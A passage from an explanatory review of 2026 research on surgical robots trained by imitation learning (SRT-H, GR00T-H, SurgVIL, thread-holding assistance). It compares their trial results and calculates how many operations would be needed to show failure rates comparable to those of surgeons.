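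SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of eight new organs without anyone correcting it, although people loaded the clips and changed the instruments. In a preliminary comparison with one expert surgeon, it moved the instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly but took about 41% longer. Both made the clipping and cutting motions with instruments altered not to clip or cut anything, so that they could work on the same organs. The comparison therefore did not measure how often either would have injured a patient.

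### Holding the thread for a surgeon

In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a low-cost robot arm an easier job. When a surgeon sews a long wound, an assistant takes hold of the loose thread after each stitch and keeps it taut. They trained the arm to do this on a silicone pad, using 160 demonstrations totaling less than an hour of movement.

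The researchers had one person, described only as a teleoperator, give all 160 demonstrations to keep the style consistent. The study therefore can't show what happens when a robot learns from people of different skill. The researchers suggest collecting data from several operators as a next step.

They compared four types of policy, each in 20 attempts at grasping a thread that a person held still. ACT, a fairly small network trained from scratch, succeeded in 50% of attempts. A diffusion policy and a small pretrained model each succeeded in 65%, and π0, a much larger model pretrained on data from many robots, succeeded in 75%. With only 20 attempts each, these differences could be due to chance. Removing the blue surgical drape around the pad had a clearer effect. ACT and the diffusion policy then each succeeded in only 10% of attempts, while π0 succeeded in 50%. Most of the failures with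 the drape in place came from misjudging how far away the thread was, a perception problem that a more skilled demonstrator would probably not have solved.

The researchers then had π0 assist a surgeon who was sewing the pad. It handled 23 of 25 stitches correctly, or 92%, but completed only three of five rounds of five stitches. If each stitch independently has a 92% chance of success, a round of five will succeed 66% of the time, so this result is about what one would expect. The surgeon could also nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons do for human assistants. Wang and colleagues did not test a human assistant on the same task for comparison.

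### A pool from more than 50 institutions

The largest pool of surgical demonstrations, *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026), records skill. It combines 119 datasets from more than 50 institutions and 20 types of robot, with 780 hours of video and matching records of the robots' movements. JIGSAWS, the collection with eight surgeons, contains about three hours.

Each dataset's description gives the operators' skill level, for example "expert surgeon" or "machine-learning researcher". An engineer could use these labels to weight the datasets or to train a policy that responds to a requested skill level, but couldn't use them to tell the better surgeons in a dataset from the worse ones, because each label covers the whole dataset. Most of the demonstrations are successful, and the researchers recommend collecting failures in future.

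The researchers used 601 hours of the pool to train GR00T-H, a model for surgical robots, without weighting the data by skill. They weighted most datasets by size, but limited a very large set of hospital operations recorded on one company's robot, the Versius, to 20% of the training steps so that no single robot or type of task would dominate.

This limit affects whose behaviour the model learns. The company contributed 489 hours of hospital operations. If all of them were among the 601 hours, the other 112 hours made up 80% of the training steps, and an hour of real surgery had about a seventeenth of the weight of an hour of other data. Some of the demonstrators in that other data may have been researchers rather than surgeons. The limit is sensible for a model that has to control many robots, but it shows that a technical decision can change how much each demonstrator counts without anyone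 considering their skill.

Training on surgical recordings from many people made the robot much better at suturing. The researchers gave GR00T-H and the general robot model it was built on the same six hours of extra training on Haworth and colleagues' suturing task. Averaged over the parts of the task, GR00T-H succeeded about 73% of the time and the general model about 37%. GR00T-H also completed 5 whole stitches out of 20, while the general model and two other policies completed none. But the researchers didn't train a version on the expert surgeons' data alone, so these results don't show whether that would have worked better than the pooled recordings.

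In a harder test on pork belly, GR00T-H attempted each of the 29 steps of a stitch ten times and succeeded 64% of the time on average. It succeeded every time at tying knots but only two or three times out of ten at cutting the thread. If the steps succeeded or failed independently, the four least reliable ones alone would keep the rate of complete stitches below 1%.

Data from one site can give good results on short tasks too. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors*, trained a policy on 200 demonstrations per task and added a network that estimates depth from a surgical camera's two images. The policy looped a thread for a knot in 7 out of 10 attempts and made the motions for separating a gallbladder from the liver, without cutting any tissue, in 6 out of 10. Two standard policies trained on the same demonstrations almost always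 failed at both tasks, so the better view of the scene made a large difference here.

### Adding videos of operations

Recordings of a robot's movements are scarce, so *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how instruments moved by using videos of operations, which are plentiful. The software adjusts a computer model of the instrument until the model's image matches each video frame, then calculates the movement from one frame to the next.

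They combined the videos with demonstrations recorded on practice models and tested two tasks, picking up a needle and cutting a clipped duct or artery. For the cutting task, they used 700 demonstrations on an artificial gallbladder and 700 video clips. The table shows the number of successful cuts out of 20 on real pig tissue. In the unusual cases, the duct and artery had swapped places or were still partly covered by tissue.

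| Policy | Normal, practice model only | Normal, with videos | Unusual, practice model only | Unusual, with videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3 | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| π0 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| GR00T-H | 4 | 11 | 5 | 10 |

The videos helped every policy, and more practice demonstrations would not have helped as much. In the needle task, ACT succeeded on pig liver and gallbladder in 1 of 20 attempts after training on 500 practice demonstrations, and in none after training on 1,000. With 500 practice demonstrations and 500 videos, it succeeded in 10. The estimated movements mattered as well as the pictures, since most of the gain disappeared when the researchers kept the videos but set every movement in them to zero.

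Chen and colleagues report no check on the skill of the people in the videos. This matters less for the cutting task, because its clips came from the SRT-H recordings rather than from strangers' operations. The videos for the needle task came mainly from two public collections of robotic surgery. The researchers gave the videos half the weight of the practice demonstrations because the estimated movements were uncertain, not because of the surgeons' skill.

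The surgeons' skill may not yet make much difference to such a system. The estimated position of the scissors was off by 9.5 mm on average. Part of this error cancels out because the policy learns from changes in position, but the rest could easily hide the difference between an excellent surgeon's cut and an ordinary one's. The policy probably learns roughly where to go and what tissue looks like. As the estimates improve, it will also learn more of the surgeons' technique, including their bad habits, so checking their skill will matter more.

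The unusual cases also resemble the rare variant discussed earlier. Policies trained only on the practice model sometimes approached the wrong tube, and policies trained with videos did so less often. Even so, the best policies failed in half of the unusual cases. A surgeon would need to take over in any such case in a patient.

### Live animals and patients

When robots have operated on living bodies, a person has mostly been in control. In July 2026, humanoid robots performed two operations on pigs (ABC News, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026), but surgeons steered them remotely (UC San Diego, *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery*). The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* classes most commercial surgical robots as having no autonomy.

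Nelson and colleagues mention a robot that held back tissue and packed gauze by itself in a living body. Robots of this kind don't have to learn from recordings of surgeons. *The surgeon's third hand* (CUHK in Touch, 2025) describes an assistant robot that learned in a simulator, partly by reinforcement learning, and then worked on real tasks without further training.

According to the same review, some robots have matched or surpassed experts in precision and consistency when joining soft tissue. But the best-known of them, STAR, follows a planning program and hand-written rules, so its results are not evidence about imitation.

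In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, one surgeon carried out simulated gallbladder operations with an autonomous assistant and with human assistants at three levels of skill. Because the surgeon stayed the same, differences in the results could be attributed to the assistant. Researchers could use the same design to compare a policy trained on pooled demonstrations with its best, middling and weakest demonstrators.

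### How many operations without a failure

Eight successes out of eight sounds like perfect reliability, but a robot that often fails can also have a run of eight successes. Suppose it fails in a proportion p of operations, independently each time. The chance of n operations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

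(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The bound is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Showing that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p operations without a failure. The table applies this to rates from earlier sections.

| Rate to rule out | Operations needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| 14.5%, complications among the lowest-rated Michigan surgeons | 21 |
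| 5.2%, complications among the highest-rated Michigan surgeons | 58 |
| 0.5%, bile duct injury in gallbladder removal | 600 |
| 0.05%, deaths among the highest-rated Michigan surgeons' patients | 6,000 |

For SRT-H's eight operations, the rule gives an upper bound of 37.5% on the failure rate. The rule is only a rough approximation for so few cases, and the exact bound is 31%. Counting the 136 steps separately doesn't improve the bound for a whole operation. It gives a bound of 2.2% per step, but a robot that fails at 2.2% of steps fails in about 31% of 17-step operations.

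The other trials had failures, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply to them. The next table gives exact bounds, calculated in the same way.

| Trial | Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRT-H, whole clipping and cutting phase | 0 of 8 | 0% | 31% |
| Following the thread, single stitches | 2 of 25 | 8% | 23% |
| Following the thread, rounds of five | 2 of 5 | 40% | 81% |
| SurgVIL, best policy on normal pig tissue | 6 of 20 | 30% | 51% |
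| GR00T-H, whole stitches on a practice pad | 15 of 20 | 75% | 90% |

None of these bounds is close to 5.2%. A result like SRT-H's isn't even enough to tell a good surgeon from a weak one. A surgeon with a 5.2% complication rate would have eight operations in a row without a complication 65% of the time, and one with a 14.5% rate would do so 29% of the time.

The comparison also favors the robots. The Michigan figures count all complications in living patients after a whole operation, including infections and leaks that appeared days later. An organ on a laboratory bench can't develop either, and SRT-H did only one phase of the operation. The trial shows that a robot trained on people's demonstrations can clip and cut correctly on ordinary pig organs, but it can't show that the robot would injure patients as rarely as the best surgeons, or even the weakest, do.

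A run of 58 operations without a complication would be a severe test, because even the highest-rated surgeons, whose complication rate is 5.2%, would pass it less than 5% of the time. A fairer test would allow up to five complications in 70 operations. A robot as safe as the highest-rated surgeons would pass that test 84% of the time, and one no safer than the lowest-rated would pass just under 5% of the time. Showing that a robot is close to the best surgeons takes far more operations. A robot that exactly matched them would need nearly 600 to have an 80% chance of showing that its complication rate is below 7.8%, one and a half times theirs.

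Whether a robot trained on several operators can match the best of them is much easier to study on practice pads. Suppose the best operator fails at 5% of stitches and the average operator at 15%. Telling those rates apart would take about 140 stitches from each operator and from the robot, by the formula used earlier to compare two surgeons. The single operator in the thread study recorded 160 demonstrations.
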